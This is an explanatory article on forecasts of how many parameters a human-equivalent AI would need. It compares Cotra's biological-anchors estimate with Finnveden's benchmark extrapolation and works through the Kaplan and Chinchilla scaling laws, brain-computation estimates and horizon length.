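# Scaling-law forecasts of the parameter count needed for human-equivalent AI

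## The forecast and the scaling laws behind it

Scaling-law forecasts of human-equivalent AI estimate how large a neural network must be to perform a given kind of task about as well as a competent person. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of its size. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. Forecasters can extend these formulas to networks that nobody has built yet.

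Two estimates from 2020 put the necessary size at a similar number of parameters. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based hers on the computing power of the human brain in a draft report on "biological anchors". Her median estimate, which she thought as likely to be too high as too low, was about 3×10^14 parameters, some 1,700 times the size of GPT-3. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* instead used the scores of GPT-3 and its smaller versions on a set of benchmarks (standard tests with known answers) to project the scores of larger models. The extrapolated scores approached their maximum at a size "quite close" to Cotra's median.

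Using benchmark curves to check Cotra's parameter estimate depends on two assumptions in Cotra's framework. The first is that a model with enough parameters becomes human-equivalent at tasks of a given horizon length once it has trained on enough data of that horizon. Horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helps or hurts at the task. The second assumption is that short and long horizons require about the same number of parameters. Predicting the next word of a text has a very short horizon, so if benchmark curves show where a language model becomes about as good as it can get at short tasks, they also give a guess at the number of parameters needed for long ones. Finnveden concluded that the extrapolations did not contradict Cotra's estimate and "constitute some evidence for the median being roughly right".

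The strength of that evidence depends partly on how uncertain Cotra was to begin with. Her 80% interval ran from 3×10^11 to 10^18 parameters, or six and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The low end is less than twice the size of GPT-3, and the high end is well beyond the edge of Finnveden's graph. A second estimate could narrow a range that wide considerably if it were much more precise. Finnveden's estimate can't be more precise than the scaling law he used to convert scores into parameter counts.

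### Loss, compute and few-shot tests

A language model reads text as tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of a word. In training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.0, in natural-logarithm units, means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

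No model can bring the loss to zero, because no human or machine can fully predict what a writer will put next. Researchers call the lowest achievable loss the irreducible loss and the rest the reducible loss. The distinction matters for forecasting because a small drop in the total can be a large drop in the reducible part. If the irreducible loss is 1.69, lowering the total from 2.0 to 1.9 is a 5% reduction, but it removes about a third of the reducible loss.

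*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates training compute by counting arithmetic operations (FLOP). Each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more when the training procedure works back from the error to correct the parameters. Training compute is therefore about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 3×10^23 FLOP.

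Finnveden extrapolated few-shot benchmark scores. In a few-shot test, the prompt contains some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by the question, and the model's parameters do not change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also covers one-shot tests, with a single example, and zero-shot tests, with only an instruction. Examples improved GPT-3's score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 64.3% with none to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

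These quantities span so many orders of magnitude that researchers plot them on logarithmic scales, where equal distances represent equal factors. If both axes are logarithmic, a power law (one quantity varying as a fixed power of another) appears as a straight line. The line is easy to extend beyond the data, but it is hard to know how far the power law will hold.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

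Finnveden had only the first of the two laws to work with in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues had trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the loss:

L(N, D) = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

The constants are αN = 0.076, αD = 0.103, Nc = 6.4×10^13 and Dc = 1.8×10^13. Inside the bracket, the first term shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as the data grows, so the larger term contributes more to the loss. For a model with GPT-3's size and data, the terms are about 78 and 60, and the loss is 1.66. With unlimited data, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Nc and Dc depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that their values have no fundamental meaning. The fact that Nc is within a factor of five of Cotra's median therefore has no significance.

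The formula has no irreducible term, so taken literally it lets the loss fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to level off somewhere, and they found a contradiction in their own results. At around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, their separate formula for the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute began to predict losses lower than the amount of data could support. They put the uncertainty on this crossing point at about an order of magnitude either way, and expected their laws to break down at or before it. Cotra's median parameter count is some 300 times the count at the crossing point. Finnveden dealt with the contradiction by relying on L(N, D) past the crossing point and assuming a single pass through the data.

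The second law came two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and arrived at:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4·N^-0.34 + 410.7·D^-0.28

Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss. The reducible loss is the sum of the other two terms, one for having too few parameters and one for having too little data. With GPT-3's figures they come to 0.06 and 0.25, so on this formula about four fifths of GPT-3's reducible loss came from a shortage of data. (The total, 2.00, is not comparable with the 1.66 above, because the two teams used different text and different tokens.)

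### How each law splits a budget

Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss, and the two teams disagreed about what it is. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

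At 10^21 FLOP the difference is still small. Kaplan's rule gives 4.68 billion parameters and Hoffmann's 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss. Carrying both rules up to 10^24 FLOP, about three times the compute of GPT-3, widens the gap from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 8:

| Rule, at 10^24 FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
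|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, recommended split | 725 billion | 230 billion | 0.3 |
| Kaplan, L(N, D) with one pass over the data | 330 billion | 500 billion | 1.5 |
| Chinchilla, equal growth | 90 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 |
| Chinchilla, formula as published | 41 billion | 4.0 trillion | about 100 |

The second row is the relevant one for Finnveden's forecast. Choosing N and D to minimise 6 × N × D for a given loss makes the parameter count grow as roughly the 0.58 power of compute. The exponent is 0.73 under Kaplan's recommended split and 0.50 when parameters and data grow equally. In Finnveden's extrapolation, the parameter count therefore grows more slowly with compute than under Kaplan's headline advice, but faster than under equal growth.

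Hoffmann and colleagues also tested their law at large scale. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The result agreed with the Chinchilla law and not with Kaplan's, but it comes from one pair of models that also differed in a few other details, such as the optimiser.

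Hoffmann and colleagues blamed Kaplan's team's different answer on the learning-rate schedule, which controls how the size of the corrections shrinks over a training run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for all models. A model stopped partway through a long schedule looks worse than one whose schedule was planned to end there, so short training runs on little data seemed less effective than they were.

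Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to Kaplan's team leaving out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be half or more of a small model's, and many of Kaplan's models were very small. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla law at Kaplan's model sizes and counted parameters in Kaplan's way, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, for which excluding the embedding parameters raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74. Changing the schedule moved it by only 0.03, in the opposite direction from what Hoffmann's explanation requires. Five models of under five million parameters would be weak evidence alone, but the simulation supports the conclusion well. The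 result is also a reason for caution about long extrapolations, since a power law fitted the small models closely and still had the wrong slope for large ones.

### Later refits

Later work has kept equal growth of parameters and training data as a rule of thumb, but has changed the constants and widened the error bars. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from one of Hoffmann's figures and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding in the published formula had biased it further. Their refitted loss formula is 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. It gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 for Hoffmann's fitted formula and more for the rounded version in the table.

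At 10^24 FLOP, the refit gives 96 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens, almost the same as equal growth gives. Under the refit's constants, Kaplan's recommended split of 10^24 FLOP reaches a loss that the best split would reach with about a quarter of the compute.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against a range of perturbations and confirmed its guidance. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the figure again and found the same central exponent, about 0.50, but with an interval more than forty times wider than the published one. The wider interval still spans only 0.045, so over six orders of magnitude of compute, the parameter counts implied by its two ends would diverge by less than a factor of two.

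The shape of the formula is a larger source of doubt. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) showed that model size and data interact, which a plain sum of two terms rules out. They raised the sum to a fitted power, as Kaplan's formula does, and kept Chinchilla's separate exponents and irreducible loss. This cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. At the compute of today's largest training runs, their law and a Chinchilla fit give optimal ratios of tokens to parameters that differ a hundredfold, and therefore model sizes that differ tenfold.

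Even if the formula is settled, the data may not determine its constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for alternative constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run in each set, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. These factors do not carry over directly to Finnveden's forecast, which used a different formula, but he was extrapolating much further. He thought it more likely than not that near-optimal scores would be reached with five to six orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 used.

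## From brain computation to a median of 3×10^14 parameters

To reach her median, Cotra took an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, made an allowance for the shortcomings of human engineering, and worked out how many parameters a neural network doing that much computation would have. With the central figures from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the calculation is:

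parameters = (10^15 FLOP per second × 10) ÷ (30 FLOP per parameter per second) ≈ 3×10^14

Here 10^15 is the brain's computation, 10 is the allowance, and 30 is the number of operations the network performs per second for each parameter. For an AI model, a "second" means a subjective second, which is the amount of data a person would handle in one second. This removes the effect of running a model faster than a person.

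In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She pictured something like a "virtual human" that could do remote work about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. She thought such a model would be sufficient, and perhaps more than necessary, to transform the economy. Her median is therefore an estimate for a model that is roughly human-equivalent or somewhat less capable.

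### How much computation the brain performs

The 10^15 figure comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate. He gave the most weight to a method he called mechanistic, which counts the signals passing between brain cells and estimates how many operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each one.

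Brain cells called neurons send each other electrical pulses, or spikes, through junctions called synapses. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, a count accurate to within about 10%. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and decay soon after death. Most estimates of their number lie between 10^14 and 10^15.

The average firing rate of neurons is also uncertain, partly because recordings tend to pick out active neurons. Carlsmith relied mainly on the energy that spikes use. Lennie calculated from this in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second. At 1.8 per second, the spikes alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 spike per second, well below the 10 to 100 that many earlier writers had assumed. Multiplying this rate by the number of synapses gives 10^13 to 10^15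 spikes through synapses per second.

The next input is the number of operations needed to reproduce each of those events, which has not been measured. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, which a computer can reproduce with a single addition. Carlsmith assumed 1 to 100 FLOP per event to leave room for complications, which gave 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second for the whole brain. This range allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for each neuron's "decision" about whether to fire. He thought that learning would probably fit within the same range, and that other kinds of signalling in the brain would not add much, since they are mostly slower or less precise. These are reasonable guesses about which biological details matter, but scaling up one very detailed model of a single neuron could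 imply about 10^21 FLOP per second for the brain.

The other methods are too imprecise to narrow this down. Scaling up from image-recognition networks, which do some of what the visual cortex does, gave 10^13 to 3×10^17, but Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), describes two of the inputs as "very made-up". Scaling up from the retina gave 10^12 to 10^20, depending on the model of the retina. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and with the brain's 20 watts an ideal computer could perform about 7×10^21 standard operations per second. Estimates based on the brain's capacity to move information fell on both sides of 10^15, but Carlsmith had not checked them.

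Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He also warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. Earlier mechanistic estimates, which range from 10^12 to 10^17, add little support because nearly all of them multiply the number of synapses by firing rate, so a flaw in that method would make nearly all of them unreliable.

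Carlsmith's 10^15 is an estimate of how much computation would be enough, so it does not rule out a much smaller requirement, even if every input to it is right. He compared his task to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the one bridge already standing. This can show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

### The allowance for human engineering

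Cotra raised the 10^15 to 10^16 for the AI model. She explained to Filan that this factor of ten is the net result of two adjustments. She subtracted one order of magnitude because a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does, and might manage with a tenth of the brain's computation if engineers were as good as evolution. She then added two orders of magnitude because she thought the things people design tend to be about that much worse than their natural counterparts.

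She supported the second adjustment with comparisons between technology and biology. Eyes have higher resolution than cameras, take up less space and need less energy to make. Solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves, but cost far more to manufacture. These examples suggest that evolved designs are generally hard to beat, but they are weak evidence about the size of the gap for neural networks. The solar panel example also shows that which design is better can depend on the measure. Cotra's uncertainty about how a transformative model would compare with the brain was correspondingly large, at about three orders of magnitude either way. Her estimate was also for a model built with 2020 methods, and she expected the handicap to shrink as methods improved.

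### From operations to parameters

A designer can trade computation against parameter count, but networks of a given type perform a roughly fixed number of operations per parameter in each forward pass, which is one run from input to output. Simple networks perform two, as do language models making a prediction. Convolutional networks perform more because they apply the same parameters to many parts of an image. Cotra estimated 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass for typical designs.

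She then needed the number of passes per second for a model working at human speed, and chose 0.1 to 10 on three grounds:

- Each synapse in the brain carries a spike about 0.1 to 2 times a second. If parameters are the counterparts of synapses, a model should use each one about that often.
- People speak at about 2.5 words a second, read at about 4 and type at slightly more than 1. A model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes a second to keep up.
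- Human reaction time averages about 250 milliseconds and falls to about 100 for fighter pilots and the best video-game players. If each pass produces one action, matching them takes 4 to 10 passes a second.

The three arguments are reasonably consistent, though each rests on a different assumption about what a pass does. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and dividing 10^16 by that range gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters.

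The midpoint of the range, on a logarithmic scale, is 10 FLOP per parameter per second, which would give 10^15 parameters. Cotra thought higher ratios somewhat more likely, because a model with fewer parameters needs less training data, so researchers would try to get more computation out of each parameter. For simplicity, she used a single ratio of about 30 (10^1.5), which lowered the estimate to 3×10^14.

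The inputs differ a good deal in how much measurement lies behind them:

| Input | Value | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | Cell counts |
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | Microscopy, with large uncertainty |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 to 1 | Recordings and energy use |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 to 100 | Judgement about which details matter |
| Allowance for engineering | 10 | Judgement, from analogies with biology |
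| FLOP per parameter per pass | 1 to 100 | Counts for existing networks |
| Passes per second | 0.1 to 10 | Measured human speeds, plus assumptions about what a pass does |
| Ratio finally used | 30 | Judgement within the range of 0.1 to 1,000 |

Using a single ratio also made the final estimate's spread narrower than the inputs justify. Cotra gave the parameter count the same distribution as the model's computation, shifted down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, which left out the ratio's own uncertainty of four orders of magnitude. If the ratio had an 80% interval of 0.1 to 1,000, were independent of everything else and followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, the 80% interval for parameters would be about 7.6 orders of magnitude wide instead of 6.5.

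We can check the ratio for language models. At two operations per parameter per token, GPT-3 reading four words a second, or a little over five tokens, would perform about 11 operations per parameter per subjective second. A network of the same kind running on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would then have nearly 10^15 parameters, about three times Cotra's median. The difference is small compared with the width of her interval, but Finnveden's extrapolation uses models of this kind, so 10^15 is arguably the better figure to compare with his.

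The ratio of parameters to computation is different for other designs. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so they have more parameters in total for the same computation. But if a model works through many tokens of intermediate reasoning for each token of its answer, it uses its parameters again for every extra token, so 10^16 FLOP corresponds to a smaller model.

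Cotra's median is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain, but this is weak additional evidence for the median because most of the agreement comes from the method. Suppose the brain has 3×10^14 synapses, each firing once a second and performing about three operations each time. This gives the estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second. Multiplying by the engineering allowance of 10 and dividing by the ratio of 30 cancels the three operations and leaves one parameter per synapse. The parameter and synapse counts could differ widely only if the allowance or the ratio had been very different, and the argument from synaptic firing had already treated parameters as the counterparts of synapses.

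### The genome anchor

The three neural network hypotheses, out of six in Cotra's framework, share the median of 3×10^14 parameters. They differ in horizon length, which affects the amount of training data. Another of the six, the genome anchor, starts from the same 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but ends with about 400,000 times fewer parameters.

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and under this hypothesis a transformative model would have about one parameter per byte, or 7.5×10^8. Cotra allowed roughly three orders of magnitude either way. The reasoning is that evolution searched through compact genomes containing instructions for growing a large brain, rather than through all possible large brains, and human researchers might be able to do the same. GPT-3 has more than 200 times as many parameters but performs far less computation than the hypothesized model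 would. A genome-sized model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would perform about 13 million operations per parameter each second. Talking to Filan, Cotra described such a model as having "weirdly few parameters".

Cotra considered two readings. On the first, researchers could design a network this compact within a few years. She was very sceptical, because cutting an ordinary network's parameters by a factor of a million would require a great deal of knowledge about how the brain works, whereas building an ordinary network requires little. If compact designs were easy to find, researchers would already have been using them to save on training. There was also little evidence that standard training methods could search for such designs. On the second reading, the model is an ordinary large network, and the genome only indicates how much of its training must be long-horizon experience. Cotra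 found this more plausible but still doubted it.

Her main reason was a calculation about mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. She had argued that a model might need at least 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, about a tenth of the computation of a mouse brain, to learn new video games as well as a person does. If it needed only 7.5×10^8 parameters, and one hour of experience for each parameter, training would take about 2.7×10^23 FLOP and cost about $2.25 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build systems that learn complex skills as quickly as people do, which she took as substantial evidence against the hypothesis. The evidence was perhaps weaker than that, because 2.7×10^23 FLOP is close to the training compute of GPT-3, and very few projects of any kind had used so much by July 2020.

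The genome anchor matters here mainly because it shows that the brain's computation barely constrains the parameter count unless one also assumes a type of network. Its central value is 400 times smaller than the low end of Cotra's 80% interval. That interval therefore applies to networks with a conventional ratio of computation to parameters, and does not include her uncertainty about whether a transformative model would have such a ratio. This matters little for a comparison with Finnveden, because GPT-3 has a conventional ratio.

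### Whether the brain is a relevant yardstick

Some critics reject brain computation as a starting point. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critique written as an imaginary dialogue, argues that the computing power needed for human-level AI depends on how much its builders know about making minds, and that we know almost nothing about how one varies with the other. Yudkowsky is confident that, with enough knowledge, someone could build a mind as capable as a human one that uses fewer operations per second than the brain does.

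One of his reasons is that neurons are slow. Most fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel. A fast processor can do the work of many slow ones by taking their steps in turn, but many slow processors can't always match a fast one, because some calculations need each result before the next step can begin. Some tasks that take a great deal of computation in a brain should therefore take little on a chip. He also notes that, by his figures, the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Carlsmith similarly argued that there may be room for improvement, because evolution had to keep the brain small, low in energy use and possible to grow, and could never redesign it from scratch.

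Yudkowsky also had a precedent in a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second and expected human-level AI by about 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In her interview with Filan, Cotra said such forecasts failed because they left out the work of finding the right program once the hardware exists. She accounted for that work by estimating how much computation it would take to train the model.

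Yudkowsky's arguments about efficiency give good reason to think that a human-equivalent model could be smaller than Cotra's median. They don't show how much smaller, or that anyone could have built one with 2020 methods, which are the methods her median concerns. His point about ignorance is harder to answer, because the two orders of magnitude Cotra added for poor engineering are in effect a guess about the relation he says nobody knows. Cameras and solar panels are weak evidence for that guess.

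One can test the yardstick informally by comparing AI models with animals whose brains are about as powerful. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky noted that large models from before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain by this measure, and that an intern at Open Philanthropy had found that the most impressive things bees do were within reach of AI. GPT-3 was slightly smaller than a mouse brain, but Karnofsky thought it wrote rather like a person who spends no more than a second thinking about each word. Mice can't write, so the result depends heavily on which ability one compares.

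Cotra argued that the alternatives are worse. The obvious one is to extrapolate AI's progress over the past 20 years, but, as she told Filan, people disagree about how to measure that progress. Someone who counts the share of jobs that AI has automated might conclude that human-level AI is a thousand years away, while someone who lists solved problems such as vision and language might say a couple of years. Brain computation is at least somewhat measurable. Benchmark scores are measurable too, so Finnveden's method avoids the worst of this problem, although someone still has to decide which score counts as human-level.

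Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He defended it against sceptics in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Cotra did not claim precision either. When she released the draft, she wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux". The brain is a defensible starting point for an estimate with several orders of magnitude on either side, because it is the only working example of human-level intelligence and an estimate that wide does not depend on the brain being close to optimal.

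Later events partly support both Cotra and Yudkowsky. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra's largest mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, rather than anything in the anchors. She expected better algorithms to make each unit of training compute about 30% more effective every year, but the actual gain was about 200%. Over five years, her rate reduces the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 4, and the actual rate by a factor of about 240. Alexander also found that neural networks had kept improving with scale much as Cotra assumed, without the complete change of approach Yudkowsky had expected. The faster progress supports Yudkowsky's claim that the requirement depends on what builders know, though these figures are for training compute, and parameter counts need not fall at the same rate.

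## Horizon length and the amount of training data

The compute needed to train a human-equivalent model depends not only on its parameter count but also on how much data it needs, which Cotra thought could vary enormously with the task. In her framework, this variation comes from the effective horizon length, which is the average amount of data, in subjective seconds, needed to judge with reasonable confidence whether a small change to the model helps or hurts. For next-word prediction it is about a second or less, because each prediction can be checked immediately against the actual next word. If a model ran a company, months might pass before anyone could tell whether a change in its decision-making was an improvement.

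### The training formula

Cotra estimated training compute as:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length and P is the number of parameters. The model needs K × P^α samples, each lasting one horizon. Cotra fitted K and α to the behaviour of existing models, which gave values of about 1,700 and about 0.8.

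At her median of 3×10^14 parameters, derived from brain computation, the model needs 1,700 × (3×10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5×10^14 samples, or about two per parameter. If the model uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and the horizon is one second, training takes about 6.5×10^30 FLOP. With a horizon of one year, or about 3.2×10^7 seconds, training takes about 2×10^38 FLOP.

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three categories, each spanning three orders of magnitude:

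| Category | Range of horizons | Median horizon | Formula with central values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2×10^32 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 2×10^35 FLOP | 3×10^34 FLOP |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 2×10^38 FLOP | 10^38 FLOP |

Her medians are lower than the central values imply, presumably because she combined probability distributions for the inputs, including K and α. Either way, the choice of horizon changes the answer by six or seven orders of magnitude. She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

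The one-second figure agrees with later scaling laws. The rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues is 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with 3×10^14 parameters needs 6×10^15 tokens and about 1.1×10^31 FLOP of training compute.

Cotra also applied the formula to a model that could learn new video games as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3×10^9 parameters, and got 2×10^25 FLOP, or $200 million. These results are correct for 3×10^9 parameters, but the printed calculation has 10^11 in place of the parameter count, which would give about 4×10^26 FLOP and a cost of nearly $4 billion. The error does not affect her argument that it was unsurprising nobody had built such a model, because it would cost a lot and earn little.

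One early reader of the draft complained that the units were unclear. An amount of data should be in bits or tokens, but the formula uses subjective seconds per sample. Converting between them requires assuming how long a brain would take to process the same data. For text the ambiguity is small, since a person reads about five tokens a second. It is harder to say how many seconds of experience make up one sample of running a company.

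Other readers disagreed about whether the horizon belongs to a task or to a training run. In Cotra's framework, a model trains on a single transformative task, so the two horizons are the same. If a model instead learns to predict text first and then gets a little training on a task with a longer horizon, the task's horizon may be long while the average over the whole training run is short.

### One parameter count for every horizon

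Horizon length enters the formula only as a multiplier on the amount of data. Cotra used the same distribution of parameter counts for short, medium and long horizons because she derived it from the brain's computation, which doesn't depend on the task. Finnveden's inference from short benchmark questions depends on this assumption.

The assumption would hold if a longer horizon multiplied the data requirement by the same factor for models of every size. Training compute would then rise in the same proportion for all of them, and the size that reaches a given performance with the least compute would not change. But if long horizons handicapped small models more than large ones, the most compute-efficient size would be larger for long tasks, and benchmark curves would underestimate it.

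The error could also go the other way. Cotra imagined a simulated body with many muscles that earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 time steps. Learning to move at all is complicated but gives quick feedback, while the rule to keep going left is very simple and needs few parameters, even though feedback on it takes 10,000 steps. If real long-horizon skills are like this, they add little to the size of a model that already has the short-horizon ones.

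### Why Cotra expected long horizons

Cotra's argument for long horizons begins with how much data AI systems need to learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, trained on 400,000 subjective years of the game, and OpenAI's Dota 2 system trained on 7,000. Human professionals reach that level in a few years. By her count, GPT-3 had read about 3,000 years' worth of text, yet it was much less useful than a person in virtually every language-based job. These systems learned by stochastic gradient descent, which makes small corrections to the parameters after each batch of data, whereas people can reason about what new information implies. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more data-efficient.

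She thought a single transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. It would either replace workers in many jobs or do research in fields that its training data did not cover. She doubted anyone could write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand, so she expected researchers to rely on meta-learning, in which gradient descent finds a model with its own, better way of learning.

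Training a model to learn better may need a long horizon, because its improvement can be judged only after it has tried to learn something. Natural selection probably improved animals' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting several months or years. Cotra used the length of a generation as a "naive" default for the horizon.

Generation times are a weak basis for estimating horizon length, because they show how often natural selection happened to give feedback, and researchers can test a model's ability to learn much sooner. Cotra's video-game example assumes that an hour of play is enough. Her premise about inefficient learning has better support. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) estimates that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of Dota 2 to match what an infinitely large version of its model would learn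 from five billion interactions, which makes the person 100 to 1,000 times more data-efficient. Hilton, Tang and Schulman trained their models from scratch, though, and expected pretraining to narrow the gap.

### How training might avoid them

Cotra also listed several ways in which developers might get long-horizon abilities from short-horizon training:

- **Imitation.** A model can learn to produce behaviour that is hard to distinguish from an expert's. It gets feedback on each step without waiting for the outcome.
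- **Human feedback.** People who know which actions tend to pay off can reward them immediately. Cotra compared this to children who do their homework for an adult's approval and benefit years later.
- **Composing short steps.** A model can learn short pieces of reasoning, string many of them together to reach a difficult decision, and then learn to imitate the result directly. DeepMind trained its Go player AlphaGo Zero in a similar way.
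- **Generalisation.** A model that learns arithmetic on short numbers may pick up rules that also work on long ones.

Developers might also be able to choose work that gives feedback fairly soon, such as a venture capitalist's decisions about separate companies. OpenAI's Dota 2 system is a partial precedent for succeeding with a short horizon. Its horizon was about two minutes, while a game lasts about 20 minutes, but it played very well, largely because its excellent close combat made up for mediocre strategy.

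Real training would mix horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the data has a horizon of one second, the same fraction of what remains has a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to a billion seconds. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

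When she began the project, Cotra was most sympathetic to the view that long-horizon data would account for most of the training compute. Even if only 1% of the data needed a horizon of a year, the average horizon would be more than three days. By the end, she was very uncertain between this view and the view that predicting text would teach a model most of what it needs, with little further training for each new skill. She expected techniques for shortening horizons to take years to develop, and found it more plausible that they would reduce the average horizon to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

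### Experiments on horizon length

Hilton and colleagues tested the claim that data requirements grow in proportion to the horizon. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives rewards and adjusts its parameters to earn more of them. The model labeled handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Each image was independent of the others, and the model received a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

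Hilton and colleagues lengthened the horizon artificially by making the training algorithm credit each reward to earlier answers as well as to the one that earned it. They varied the span of this credit, h, from 1 to 256 steps. At longer horizons, the algorithm therefore had to find the effect of each answer among the rewards for many unrelated ones.

They had worked out in advance what should happen. The random variation in each correction to the parameters is approximately:

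Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the variation inherent in the task, and Π measures the variation that comes from crediting rewards to the wrong answers. When h is 1, the expression in brackets is zero and only Σ remains. As h grows, the bracket grows almost linearly with it. Averaging over c times as many samples cancels a c-fold increase in variation, so the number of samples needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon h.

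As predicted, the number of samples the models needed to reach 99% accuracy was close to an affine function of the horizon length h, although the fit was worse at short horizons and for larger models. At very short horizons the number fell as h increased. Hilton and colleagues suspected that poorly chosen training settings caused this.

The fixed amount matters because Cotra's formula leaves it out. If the fixed amount is 1,000 times what each extra step adds, lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 256 raises the data requirement by only about a quarter, while lengthening it from 1 step to a million raises the requirement a thousandfold. Cotra's proportional rule is therefore right for long enough horizons, but Hilton and colleagues could not say whether any realistic tasks have horizons that long.

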